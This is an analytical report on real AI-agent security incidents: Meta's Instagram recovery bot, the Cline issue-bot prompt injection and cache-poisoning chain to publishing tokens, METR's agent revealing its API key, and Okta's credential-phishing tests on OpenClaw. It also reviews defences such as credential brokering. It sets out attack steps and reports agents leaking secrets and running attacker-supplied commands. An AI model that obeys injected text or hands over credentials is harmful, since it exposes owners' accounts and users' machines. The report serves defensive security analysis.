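This contradicts Meta's statement in the letter that it removed the vulnerable code from the live service. Some of the later reports may have ordinary explanations. Owners may only have noticed on Tuesday what had happened days earlier, and Meta was itself sending password reset emails, which recipients could easily mistake for an attack. Sellers of stolen usernames also had a reason to claim they could get more. But Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, said that after Meta announced the fix, somebody took over one of her accounts and changed the password on another.

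In the letter, Meta wrote on 5 June that it "will fix the authentication check" before relaunching the tool, so it had stopped the attack by switching the tool off but had not yet corrected the faulty check. It was also reviewing similar recovery processes across its services. The Telegram claim would be plausible if another route led to the same check, but nobody has publicly shown that one did.

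### Was the model persuaded, or was there no check?

Early reports mostly said that attackers had tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs that AI bots are as eager to help and as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff. The Decoder called the attack a prompt injection.

In its letter, Meta gives a different cause. Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but because of a bug elsewhere in the code, the software did not properly check whether the address in a request matched the one on the account. When the addresses differed, the system sent the reset link to the new address, when it should have rejected the request.

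If Meta's explanation is right, the model's job was to pass on requests for reset links and other software was supposed to stop the bad ones, so attackers did not have to persuade the model of anything. The request in the video fits this explanation, since it used no elaborate story or disguised instructions. Even before Meta published its explanation, Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that let it complete an entire account recovery.

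Meta has an interest in blaming ordinary code, because it is promoting AI support across its services. But this explanation also embarrasses Meta, since comparing two email addresses is an elementary check. Misleading an attorney general about a breach would also be a serious risk for the company. The best-supported explanation is therefore that the software did not enforce the check on the route the attackers used.

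It is unknown whether the model was also supposed to check something. The letter does not describe the model's instructions or explain whether some requests led to the faulty code while others went through a working check. It also does not mention linking a new email address, the central step in the video.

The answer determines what Meta needs to repair. If the model had been the only safeguard, Meta could have trained it to be more suspicious, but some attackers would still have found wording that worked. Software that compares email addresses gives the same result however someone words the request. Training the model without adding that check would also have left the recovery software vulnerable to anyone who found another way to call it.

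In an intermediate design, the software requires proof of identity but relies on the model to determine whether the user has provided it. An attacker could then influence the result of the check through the conversation. Moving that decision outside the model would fix this.

The diagnosis also affects testing. Testers could have found the bug that Meta describes by sending the recovery software one request with the wrong email address. Finding out whether a model can be talked out of a rule takes many conversations, and even a long run of refusals does not prove that the next attempt will fail. Meta said in its March announcement that it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems, in a passage mainly about content moderation. Tests of the assistant's answers alone could have missed a fault in the code behind it.

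The Decoder and Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) both describe the assistant as a confused deputy. The description fits because the assistant could trigger a reset for an account that the person in the chat had no right to access. But the usual remedy, delegated identity, requires the user to be logged in already. Someone locked out of Instagram cannot log in, and Meta does not know whose permissions that person should have until the recovery is complete.

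### What two-factor authentication stopped

Reports also differ on whether 2FA protected accounts. The Decoder says the attackers bypassed it entirely. IBTimes UK's *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* makes the same claim in its headline, but the article quotes Dark Web Informer, a researcher who follows underground markets, as saying the method reset passwords on accounts without 2FA.

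Meta's letter says an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled 2FA. According to Krebs, the hackers who published the video said the same, though they might have been expected to exaggerate what their method could do. Engadget's correction of 10 June probably explains much of the disagreement. Attackers could request password resets for accounts with 2FA but could not take those accounts over, because the login page still asked for the second factor even though the recovery process did not.

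Wong's claim does not fit this explanation, because she said that the account she lost had 2FA enabled. Meta's total of 20,225 cannot confirm or refute her claim, since it includes only accounts without 2FA. The evidence strongly suggests that 2FA stopped the published method, but Wong's case remains unexplained, and the attacker may have used a different method.

Krebs notes that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form of 2FA that Instagram offers, would probably have been enough to stop the attack. The second factor worked because the login page required it separately, and nothing an attacker typed to the assistant could change that requirement.

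### The comparison with a deceived help-desk worker

Criminals were deceiving human support staff long before companies gave the job to AI. In help-desk fraud, a caller pretends to be a customer or colleague who has lost access and persuades an employee to reset a password or change a phone number. Goldin's comparison starts from the fact that callers deceive such employees, and TechCrunch mentions that thieves used to obtain valuable usernames by methods that included bribing insiders at telecoms companies. The Next Web is therefore too generous to human support when it argues that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity before changing the email address.

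Neither an employee nor an AI assistant can establish from a conversation alone that someone owns an account. Both need other evidence, such as a code sent to a phone that the owner registered earlier. An employee on the phone can hear a caller hesitate, call back on a number already on file, or consult a supervisor, but a confident caller may have a convincing story and the answers to the usual security questions, which are often easy to look up. Meta's assistant received typed messages, along with whatever information the surrounding software gave it.

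The difference in speed is much larger. Meta advertised that its assistant typically responded in under five seconds at any time of day. A caller who deceives one employee gets one account, and may reach a more sceptical colleague the next time. Paganini points out that an AI system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times without growing tired or suspicious. Meta's upper bound averages about 460 accounts a day between 17 April and 31 May, although the attacks were probably not spread evenly.

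Automation also let Meta stop the attacks faster once it knew about them, because it could switch off one tool instead of warning or retraining a whole support department. But no one at Meta discovered the attacks for more than six weeks. In March, the company had described an AI system that caught a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, followed by a password change and edits to the profile. An attacker using a VPN near the owner's home would not have appeared to log in from a new location.

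The service therefore needs to verify account ownership through a system that the conversation cannot influence. The assistant can still explain the process and start a request, as long as separate software decides whether to grant it. The Decoder suggests requiring confirmation through the original email address or a device the owner has already verified.

Some genuine owners have lost both their email address and their phone. A strict rule would lock them out for good, and they are among the people who most need account recovery. In its December post, Meta offered an optional selfie video as another way to prove identity. The Decoder and Malwarebytes repeat a claim that attackers got past this kind of check with AI-generated videos made from the victims' Instagram photos. Meta's letter does not mention such videos, and neither report independently confirms the claim. It would help in these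 cases if Meta waited several days and sent warnings to every old contact address before handing over an account, because an owner who still had access to any of them could object.

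## Cline's issue bot: from an issue title to release credentials

Meta's support assistant could give an account away because Meta had connected it to the recovery system. Somebody probably stole Cline's publishing credentials through its issue bot, even though the bot was not connected to them.

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use inside a code editor or from the command line. Its makers build it in public on GitHub, a site where programmers store and manage code. On 21 December 2025 they added an AI bot to respond to newly reported problems. In February 2026 somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

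### How Cline built and published its software

Anyone with a GitHub account can report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue, which is a public post on a project's page. Somebody then has to read it, label it and reply. Maintainers call this triage, and it takes a lot of time on a popular project.

GitHub also runs routine jobs for a project through its GitHub Actions service. The maintainers write a workflow, a file that lists the steps of a job and the event that starts it, such as a new issue or a set time of day. GitHub runs the steps on a temporary computer. The workflows that test, assemble and publish software make up a project's build pipeline. Cline's pipeline ran at about 2 a.m. UTC each night, assembling the latest code and publishing it as a test version.

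Software like Cline depends on many packages written by other people, and downloading them for every build is slow, so a workflow can save copies in a cache, which remains after the temporary computer running the workflow is gone. Every workflow that runs on a repository's main branch can read from and write to the same cache, even if the workflow's author never set up caching.

A workflow publishes a release using a token, a secret string that works like a password. Cline's nightly release job had access to three tokens. One was for npm, the registry developers use to install Cline's command-line tool. The others were for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute Cline's editor extension.

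The security researcher Adnan Khan found that these tokens could also publish Cline's production releases. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, while npm ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and package for its test and production versions, so separate tokens for the nightly job would not have limited the damage.

### What the bot was allowed to do

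The bot used a ready-made GitHub integration for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, only people with permission to change the repository can trigger the integration. Cline turned that restriction off because most people who report bugs are outsiders. The bot copied the title of each new issue into the model's prompt. It also gave the model tools to edit files, search the web and run shell commands, typed instructions that can make a computer do almost anything.

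Cline had applied least privilege to the bot's repository access but not to its tools, so its GitHub permissions were much narrower. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, reports that the bot could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code. Apart from its limited GitHub token, the only secret directly exposed to the bot was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. Someone who reviewed only these permissions might have concluded that an attacker could only run up Cline's bill and post unwanted comments.

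Rizwan later described giving a model shell access while it reads strangers' text as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### The route through the shared cache

The attack Khan described begins with indirect prompt injection. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the bot to install a software package before it continues, and the bot does so with a shell command. Packages can contain scripts that run automatically during installation, so the attacker's code starts before the model can inspect it, and from then on the attacker no longer needs the model.

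The temporary computer cannot publish anything, but code running on it can write to the cache. GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and the bot lacked permission to delete one. However, GitHub removes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker can fill the cache until the genuine entries are removed, then store altered ones in their place. GitHub used to remove entries only once every 24 hours, which made this method much harder. On 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its bot, GitHub began removing them as soon as the cache exceeded the limit.

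The next nightly job loads the altered files as though they were its own saved packages. The attacker's code then runs in a job with access to the publishing tokens and can copy them.

Both the bot and the nightly job act as confused deputies in this chain, although the nightly job, like the compiler at Tymshare, contains no language model. Every permission check would pass, because GitHub allowed the bot's workflow to write to the cache and the nightly job to read from it, and the registries accepted the tokens.

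The bot could therefore reach the publishing tokens, although it had no permission to read them. To discover this, someone would have had to check which other jobs read what the bot could write, because the bot's list of permissions could not have shown it.

### A fix that missed one token

Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote again on 8 January and messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January. He sent a final email on 7 February and received only a ticket number. On 9 February, 39 days after his first report, he published his findings, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

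Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens. It replaced the two for the editor extension, but Rizwan writes that it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's management page for the organisation, which did not list the exposed token and so showed no active tokens.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. The npm claim was plausible, since the exposed token still worked. The OpenVSX claim conflicts with Cline's account, which says the company had already replaced that token.

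At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline had removed the bot by then, but the attacker no longer needed it. Cline had told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had helped reduce its exposure. But that rule applied only to Cline's own release process, and someone with a valid token could publish a package directly to npm.

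*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Earlier releases had come from an automated workflow and carried a cryptographic record of where they were built, but version 2.3.0 came from a user account and had no such record. Endor Labs, another security company, noticed the same differences. npm still accepted the package because the token used to publish it was valid.

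Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and seven minutes later marked the unauthorised version, 2.3.0, as one to avoid, according to its security advisory in OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script*. Version 2.3.0 had been available for about eight hours.

### What the unauthorised version did

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release, with one added instruction that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and open files. Cline reported finding no malicious code in the release.

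Likhith estimates that people and automated systems downloaded the version about 4,000 times. An excerpt from the security company Socket in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts Cline's usual npm downloads at around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so the estimate is close to the usual number for that length of time. It doesn't measure how many people were affected, because one developer can download a package several times and build pipelines download packages automatically. grith's headline, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, treats each download as a separate machine, which claims more than the figure supports.

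Security companies disagreed with Cline about how harmless OpenClaw was. In Cline's statement, Rizwan writes that it "does not pose a security risk". Likhith calls it particularly dangerous to install without consent, because it keeps running in the background and can reach passwords and keys on the computer. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions from before 29 January, but this is less relevant here because the added instruction fetched the latest version. Endor Labs told affected users to remove OpenClaw but saw no need at that point to replace their credentials. None of these accounts reports anyone taking control of the installed copies. Cline's statement is still too reassuring, because software with such broad access adds risk to a computer whose owner doesn't know it is there.

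Cline says the incident did not affect its VS Code extension, its JetBrains plugin or its source code. It compared every release from 21 December to 17 February with its code or with records of authorised workflow runs, and found no other unauthorised version. The JetBrains plugin had separate credentials in a separate repository. Cline also says nobody accessed user data. The audit it describes covered releases and code changes, not users' computers, so this claim depends mainly on what the package contained.

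The outcome could have been much worse. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that Cline had more than five million users and that its editor extension could update automatically. An attacker with a working marketplace token could have sent many of those users malicious code with access to their source code and login keys.

### Whether the attacker really came in through the bot

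It is well established that someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0. How they got the token is inferred, although the evidence has become stronger since Khan's first report.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic key. Claude installed his package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The copy's workflow was almost identical to Cline's, so the test is good evidence that the real bot would have done the same. It does not show that the later steps worked in Cline's pipeline. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in build pipelines, explains that an attack's success depends on details that simulated tests were not designed to reproduce, such as network rules, how a pipeline stores credentials and the exact permissions of each job.

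Khan also found signs of a real attack. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed several times in a way characteristic of a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache attacks. He concluded that somebody had apparently poisoned the cache. He wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker had started with the issue bot, but called it "the most obvious path".

Michael Bargury, who had demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, then searched a public archive of GitHub activity. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), he reports finding a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened in Cline's repository on 28 January. Its title contained an instruction to install a package and closely resembled Khan's tests. Whoever opened the issue closed it five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

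The issue appeared 12 days before Khan published his article, so the article cannot have given the issue's author the idea for the attack. His testing may have, however. Khan had kept his report private, but he confirmed to Bargury that his mirror had been public. From 2 January, anyone could have seen his test issues there, and they provided a working demonstration of the attack.

The evidence has gaps. Bargury writes that he could not recover the file containing the attacker's code, although his list of evidence marks one such file as recovered. Nobody has published a log that shows the bot obeying the issue or the tokens leaving the nightly job. The link between the account that opened the issue and the person who published version 2.3.0 is circumstantial, though Bargury has high confidence in it. He also dates the theft of the credentials to when the issue was opened, although on the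 route he describes, the attacker could not have obtained them until a nightly job ran.

Rizwan is more cautious in Cline's post-mortem, which describes what an attacker "could" have done through the bot and the cache, then states that a third party used the exposed token. It doesn't confirm that the attacker got in through the bot, but it suggests no other route. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, states as fact that an unknown actor exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. This is misleading, because Cline had removed the bot by then. If the attacker used the bot, they did so earlier and kept the token.

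The attacker very probably got in through the bot. The planted issue, the failures that began three days later and the working token fit this explanation well, and no published evidence points to another route. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point, since the same account had just tested a New Relic repository set up for that purpose and the package did little harm. That is plausible, but a bug hunter would normally report a stolen token rather than use it on other people's computers.

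### The same pattern in other products

Before Cline added its bot, security researchers had publicly warned about the configuration Cline would use. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) describes Aikido Security's research on workflows that put strangers' text into a model's prompt and give the model powerful tools. It calls the setting that lets any GitHub user start Claude Code's integration "extremely dangerous". Underhill (2025) reported on the research in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* on 4 December, 17 days before Cline used that setting.

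Aikido's main demonstration targeted a bot that triaged issues for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The bot had access to keys for Gemini and Google Cloud, and to a GitHub token that could change issues and proposed code. Aikido tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials. Instructions hidden in an issue made the model write credentials into that issue's text, which anyone could have read on a public repository. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report.

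Daelman also writes that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but does not name them. "Affected" appears to mean that their workflows were vulnerable, since the report describes no attacks on them. Aikido's advice to restrict a bot's tools would have stopped the attack on Cline at the first step. Its advice on secrets would have helped less, because it covers secrets that a workflow exposes to the agent, and Cline's publishing tokens were in a different job.

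In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* had described a similar attack on an agent running on a developer's computer. The GitHub MCP server gives agents tools for working with GitHub. It acts through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so the agent can open the user's private repositories as well as the public ones. This delegated identity failed to protect the data for the same reason as in EchoLeak.

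The attacker posts an issue in a public repository and waits for the owner to ask the agent to look at the open issues. In Invariant Labs' test, which used Claude 4 Opus and demonstration repositories, the agent then opened private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. The pull request revealed the user's private projects, salary and plans to move to South America.

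The server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the attack by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow" instead. Cline's bot ran unattended, so nobody checked its actions before it took them.

Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that could be enforced with a product the company sold. The rule would block the leak Invariant Labs demonstrated, but it would also prevent legitimate work across two repositories. It would not have helped Cline, because the route from the bot to the publishing tokens stayed within a single repository.

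In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed "Comment and Control", an attack that worked against three agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University helped develop it. The name plays on "command and control", the channel through which hackers direct computers they have taken over. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains that GitHub served as the channel in this attack. The attacker's instructions arrived in titles and comments, and the stolen keys came back the same way. Gemini's integration, for example, posted its own key in a public issue.

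GitHub had added three defences to its Copilot agent, filtering the agent's environment, scanning for secrets and restricting network connections. Guan writes, in an account that ThreatCluster reproduces, that he bypassed all three. Network restrictions have an inherent weakness here, because an agent that works on GitHub must be able to contact GitHub. Microsoft had the same difficulty when attackers sent data out of Copilot through Microsoft's own approved services.

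GitHub limits this attack by default because it does not expose secrets to pull requests from outsiders' copies of a repository, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. That default would not have protected Cline, because its bot started whenever anyone opened an issue.

PromptPwnd, the GitHub MCP case and Comment and Control were demonstrations by researchers, and they show that the first step of the Cline attack works on several companies' models and products. In each, the agent could reach the secrets or private data itself. Cline is the only one of the four cases in which the attacker needed a second job to reach the most valuable credentials, and the only one in which somebody then used a stolen credential against the public.

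### How well Cline's remedies address the cause

Cline removed the bot and stopped using caches in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Removing the caches is the more general fix, because it also prevents an attacker who gets into another workflow without using an AI system from reaching the nightly job through a cache. Each build takes a few minutes longer as a result. The nightly job still needs outside packages, however, so a malicious package could bring an attacker's code into it directly.

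Cline also says that any future automation will be read-only and have no shell access. Without a shell, the bot could not have installed the attacker's package. The read-only rule is harder to keep because a triage bot has to post replies or add labels to be useful. The Gemini demonstration leaked credentials just by editing an issue, so if Cline builds another bot that can post, it will also need to keep valuable secrets out of that bot's environment.

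Cline now publishes to npm only through OpenID Connect (OIDC), which lets the registry verify which workflow is publishing without a permanent token. An attacker could not steal a credential and use it weeks later from another computer. Likhith writes that Cline's earlier releases already used this method. If so, the weakness on 17 February was that npm also still accepted an old token, and the important change was removing permanent tokens.

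OIDC would not stop an attacker whose code was already running inside the publishing workflow. The package would still carry a valid record of origin, because the record identifies the workflow and the source code but does not show that the cached files were clean. Cline therefore also needed to remove the caches.

Staff must now confirm that a revoked credential has stopped working, where before they relied on a management page. This addresses the mistake that made the unauthorised release possible. When Cline published the post-mortem on 24 February, it was still setting up a formal process with deadlines for answering security reports. A prompt answer to Khan's first report might have prevented the incident, since the planted issue appeared almost four weeks after that report.

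Khan also recommended publishing test versions under separate names, with credentials that cannot publish production releases. Cline did not include this in its list of changes. It replaced the tokens for its editor extension but did not report switching to short-lived credentials, though it was still reviewing its automation credentials at the time. If the nightly job still publishes the extension under Cline's main publisher account, an attacker who gets code into that job could steal a token that works for the production extension.

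## Agents asked to reveal credentials: METR's incident and Okta's tests

In March 2026 somebody stole a valuable key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, by asking one of its agents for it. The agent could read the key directly, so the attacker didn't have to go through a cache, which was the only way Cline's bot could reach the publishing tokens in a separate job.

### Why a stolen key outlasts the conversation

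An API key is a long secret string that software sends with each request so that an online service knows which account to charge and what to allow. An access token does a similar job, usually for a limited time and with limited permissions. The internet standard *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder. Most API keys work the same way. The service checks the string, but not how the sender got it.

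Someone who steers an agent through a chat can act only while they have access to the chat. But if the agent reveals a key, they can use it from any computer until it expires or its owner revokes it. The key still works after the chat is closed or the agent is shut down. For example, somebody used Cline's npm token eight days after Cline had removed its bot.

Jones and Hardt recommend that bearer tokens last an hour or less. But their example of a service issuing a token also includes a refresh token, which an application exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who gets the refresh token may be able to keep renewing the access. Many API keys have no expiry date.

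Attackers can also do more with a stolen model-provider key than run up charges. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a lab test in which researchers at the security company Darktrace used stolen credentials to send orders to a hijacked coding agent and transfer out a 1 GB file, all through Anthropic's own services. A standard API key gave access to the storage feature they used for the orders, but credentials issued through OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account, did not. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into a developer's computer, and Darktrace has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

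### How METR lost its key

METR (2026) published its own account of the theft on 31 August. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and controlling them through a web application. The researcher had deliberately made the application public, but visitors were supposed to log in through Google first. The application, which METR calls "vibe-coded" (an AI model wrote most of the code), had a fault that silently switched off the login check.

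Engineers say a system like this fails open, because it lets everyone in when a check breaks. If it had failed closed, it would have locked everyone out, including the researcher, who would soon have noticed the problem. Instead, anyone on the internet could use the application for several days.

METR suspects the attacker found it by looking through newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker prompted an agent to reveal its model-provider key, and the agent did. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server. SSH is a standard way to log in to a computer remotely, so the attacker could get back in without using the faulty web application. Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen model-provider key to run publicly available models on METR's account.

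The key worked only for public models. METR also holds keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards, but this researcher had no access to those keys. METR and its security consultancy, Calif, found no evidence that the attacker had obtained anything beyond the one key. Keeping the more sensitive keys from most staff therefore limited the damage, regardless of what the agent would reveal.

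Other thieves have since targeted the same kind of key. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports Amazon's account of a campaign in October and November 2026, in which attackers used their own agents to collect keys from exposed AI applications. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the models that searched for more keys.

### The $600,000 estimate and the three weeks

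METR estimates that the credits the attacker used would have been worth about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no money, although the title of ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* suggests otherwise. The figure doesn't measure what the developer spent to run the models or what the attacker gained. METR does not say what the attacker used the credits for.

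METR gives three reasons for not noticing the increase. Its staff routinely run huge evaluations and were used to seeing odd errors about exceeding usage limits, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding those limits. And because METR was not paying, no bill or budget would have drawn attention to the increase, and the provider offered no way at the time to cap spending on this kind of key.

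When METR realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation, it traced the usage to the researcher's server. It shut the server down, replaced every credential on it, revoked the researcher's access and wiped their laptop. It then tightened its rules on keeping METR credentials on personal machines and introduced a security review for applications that researchers want to make public. It added spending alerts where it could, began monitoring for unusual use of keys and made its credentials expire sooner.

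The rule about personal machines addresses the theft most directly, because it would have kept the key off that server. Spending alerts would have shortened the three weeks. METR lists no changes to how an agent should answer someone who asks for a secret.

### What the agent added to an ordinary software failure

A broken login check would be a serious fault in any web application, and this one let a stranger in before the model made any mistake. The agent then made the key easy to get, because the attacker could ask for it in plain language. In a conventional application with the same fault, the attacker would still have needed to find a page that displayed the key or a second flaw that exposed it.

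It is unclear how much a refusal would have helped, because METR does not publish the attacker's prompts, name the model, or say whether the agent refused at first or how the attacker added the SSH key. If the agent ran the command that added it, the attacker could probably have used a command to copy the API key too, without the model stating it. In that case a refusal would have delayed the attacker, while a working login would have kept them out.

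The model also had no need to see the key. The application around it sends the key to the provider, and the model writes the same text whether or not it can look the key up. Yet keys are often stored where an agent can read them. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines security problems in OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. It finds that OpenClaw users often keep credentials for model providers, messaging services and plug-ins in one place. One user it quotes complains of logins and bank tokens "in basic text files".

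Developers can also expose a key by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang (2026) examined skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found to debug logging. Programmers often print values to the screen to check that their code works. Agent frameworks add whatever a program prints to the model's context, so a printed key ends up there even if nobody asked for it.

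### Okta's experiments with OpenClaw

Kirk and Daly (2026) tried to manipulate OpenClaw agents, and describe in *Phishing the agent* how the agents handled secrets. Both researchers work for Okta, which sells software for managing logins and agents' identities. They tried OpenClaw with several models.

In the most detailed test, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to a Mac, including Keychain, Apple's store for passwords and tokens. Its owner controlled it through Telegram messages. In the test scenario, an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account, so the attacker's messages appeared to come from the owner.

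The attacker asked for an OAuth token but told the agent to keep it out of the chat for security reasons. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token on the Mac's screen, where a remote attacker could not read it. Kirk and Daly write that models usually resist sending secrets, so the attacker then made the agent lose its earlier context. With no record of having displayed the token, the agent answered an ordinary-looking request by sending the attacker an image of the screen.

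The agent was newly set up and had nothing saved in its long-term memory. An agent with months of notes might have kept some trace of the token, but Kirk and Daly point out that an attacker with this much control could alter or delete the notes as well.

In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an IT help-desk administrator. It was able to retrieve a Wi-Fi password because the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for certain Keychain items, and it sent the password over Telegram. Another agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account when asked, but immediately warned that the token was exposed and that the user should revoke it.

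Agents also refused some requests. One acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context but would not write code that would expose them. Agents running on Claude often recognised suspicious requests, especially after repeated attempts, and stayed cautious for the rest of the chat. One became so cautious that it would not explain how a session token was stored until the researchers reminded it that this was public.

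In the most dramatic leak, which involved no attacker, Kirk and Daly told an agent to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. The agent put every credential it had, including passwords and API keys, into the email field. It was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about the models most companies use.

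Okta reports neither the number of trials nor a success rate for any of these tests. Kirk told IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that the team "just started playing around with OpenClaw" before designing its experiments, and that an attacker has to work "long and slow" to succeed. The tests therefore show that these disclosures can happen, but not how often. The attacker in the Telegram test also started from a very strong position, since anyone who commands an agent with full access to a computer can do a great deal of harm without stealing a token. The token is still useful to the attacker because it may keep working after the owner recovers the Telegram account.

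### What refusals are worth when the agent can read the secret

Refusals make an attack harder and slower, which gives people more time to notice it. But to refuse, the model has to recognise that a request will reveal a secret. In the Telegram test, it recognised the danger of printing the token in the chat but not of sending an image that contained it. The caution Claude built up over a conversation was also part of the context, so an attacker who could erase the context could remove that caution.

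An agent also has to refuse every time, because attackers can usually try again with different wording and need only one success. The agent that leaked the Gmail token gave its user good advice, but the token was already in the chat.

A model can refuse many crude requests for secrets and still comply almost every time with a well-disguised one. In an internal exercise in February 2026, described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 used the same prompt, so this is not a general failure rate. Anthropic notes that the instructions came from the user, so its classifiers had nothing unusual to detect, and that a human contractor would have followed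 them too. It concludes that only restrictions on which files the agent could open and where it could send data would have stopped the theft.

### Letting a separate service use the key

With credential brokering, the agent never holds the real credential. It sends a request without one, a separate service (the broker) adds the credential, and the agent gets back only the result. Docker's *Credentials*, a guide to its sandboxes for running agents, describes a simple version in which a program outside the sandbox intercepts each request and replaces a placeholder with the real credential. An attacker who persuades the agent to reveal its credential gets only the placeholder.

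Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved to this kind of design for agents it runs for customers. Anthropic originally kept credentials in the same environment as the code Claude wrote, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". It considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. It now keeps OAuth tokens in a vault, and a proxy uses them when Claude calls an outside tool. For code repositories, it builds the access token into the connection when it sets up the sandbox. Anthropic says the agent never handles that token, but doesn't explain what stops code in the sandbox from reading the connection's settings.

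Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic. Code that contained no key made a successful request to GitHub from the sandbox. The researchers then searched the sandbox's settings and files for the key, and sent requests to services that repeat back whatever they receive, to see whether the broker would attach the key to a request for the wrong destination. All 16 checks passed. The test was small and did not include any attempt to manipulate a model.

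Brokering doesn't change the agent's permissions, so an agent that is allowed to delete files can still delete them for an attacker, even if it never sees the key. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgment to score eight threats before and after adding the broker, on a scale up to 25. The threat from a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the threat from a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

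At METR, a broker would have stopped the attacker from stealing the key, but the attacker could still have sent requests through the researcher's server, and with SSH access might have kept doing so for the same three weeks. A broker that also counted requests could have imposed the limit that the provider did not offer. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare whose broker limits how often an agent can send requests, where they can go and how much data they can carry.

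*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) argues that a broker should not forward whatever the agent sends, because that leaves the agent too much freedom to redirect or reshape requests. Its prototype approves a specific kind of action in advance, such as one type of request to one address with contents in a fixed format, and rejects everything else. In tests with web requests, agents given the key leaked it every time, while agents using CapSeal never did. CapSeal added a delay of about 0.15 milliseconds. The tests give no evidence that the tighter limits help, because even the systems without CapSeal made no unauthorised requests. The design also assumes that the attacker does not fully control the computer running the broker. If METR's attacker had gained administrator rights through SSH, they could also have taken the key from a broker on the same server.

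Companies can also make stolen tokens less useful by having them expire quickly. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies recommended short-lived credentials in guidance on agents, according to CyberScoop. At the average hourly rate of the METR theft, a key that expired after an hour would have limited the loss to about $1,200, provided the attacker could not get the next key the same way.

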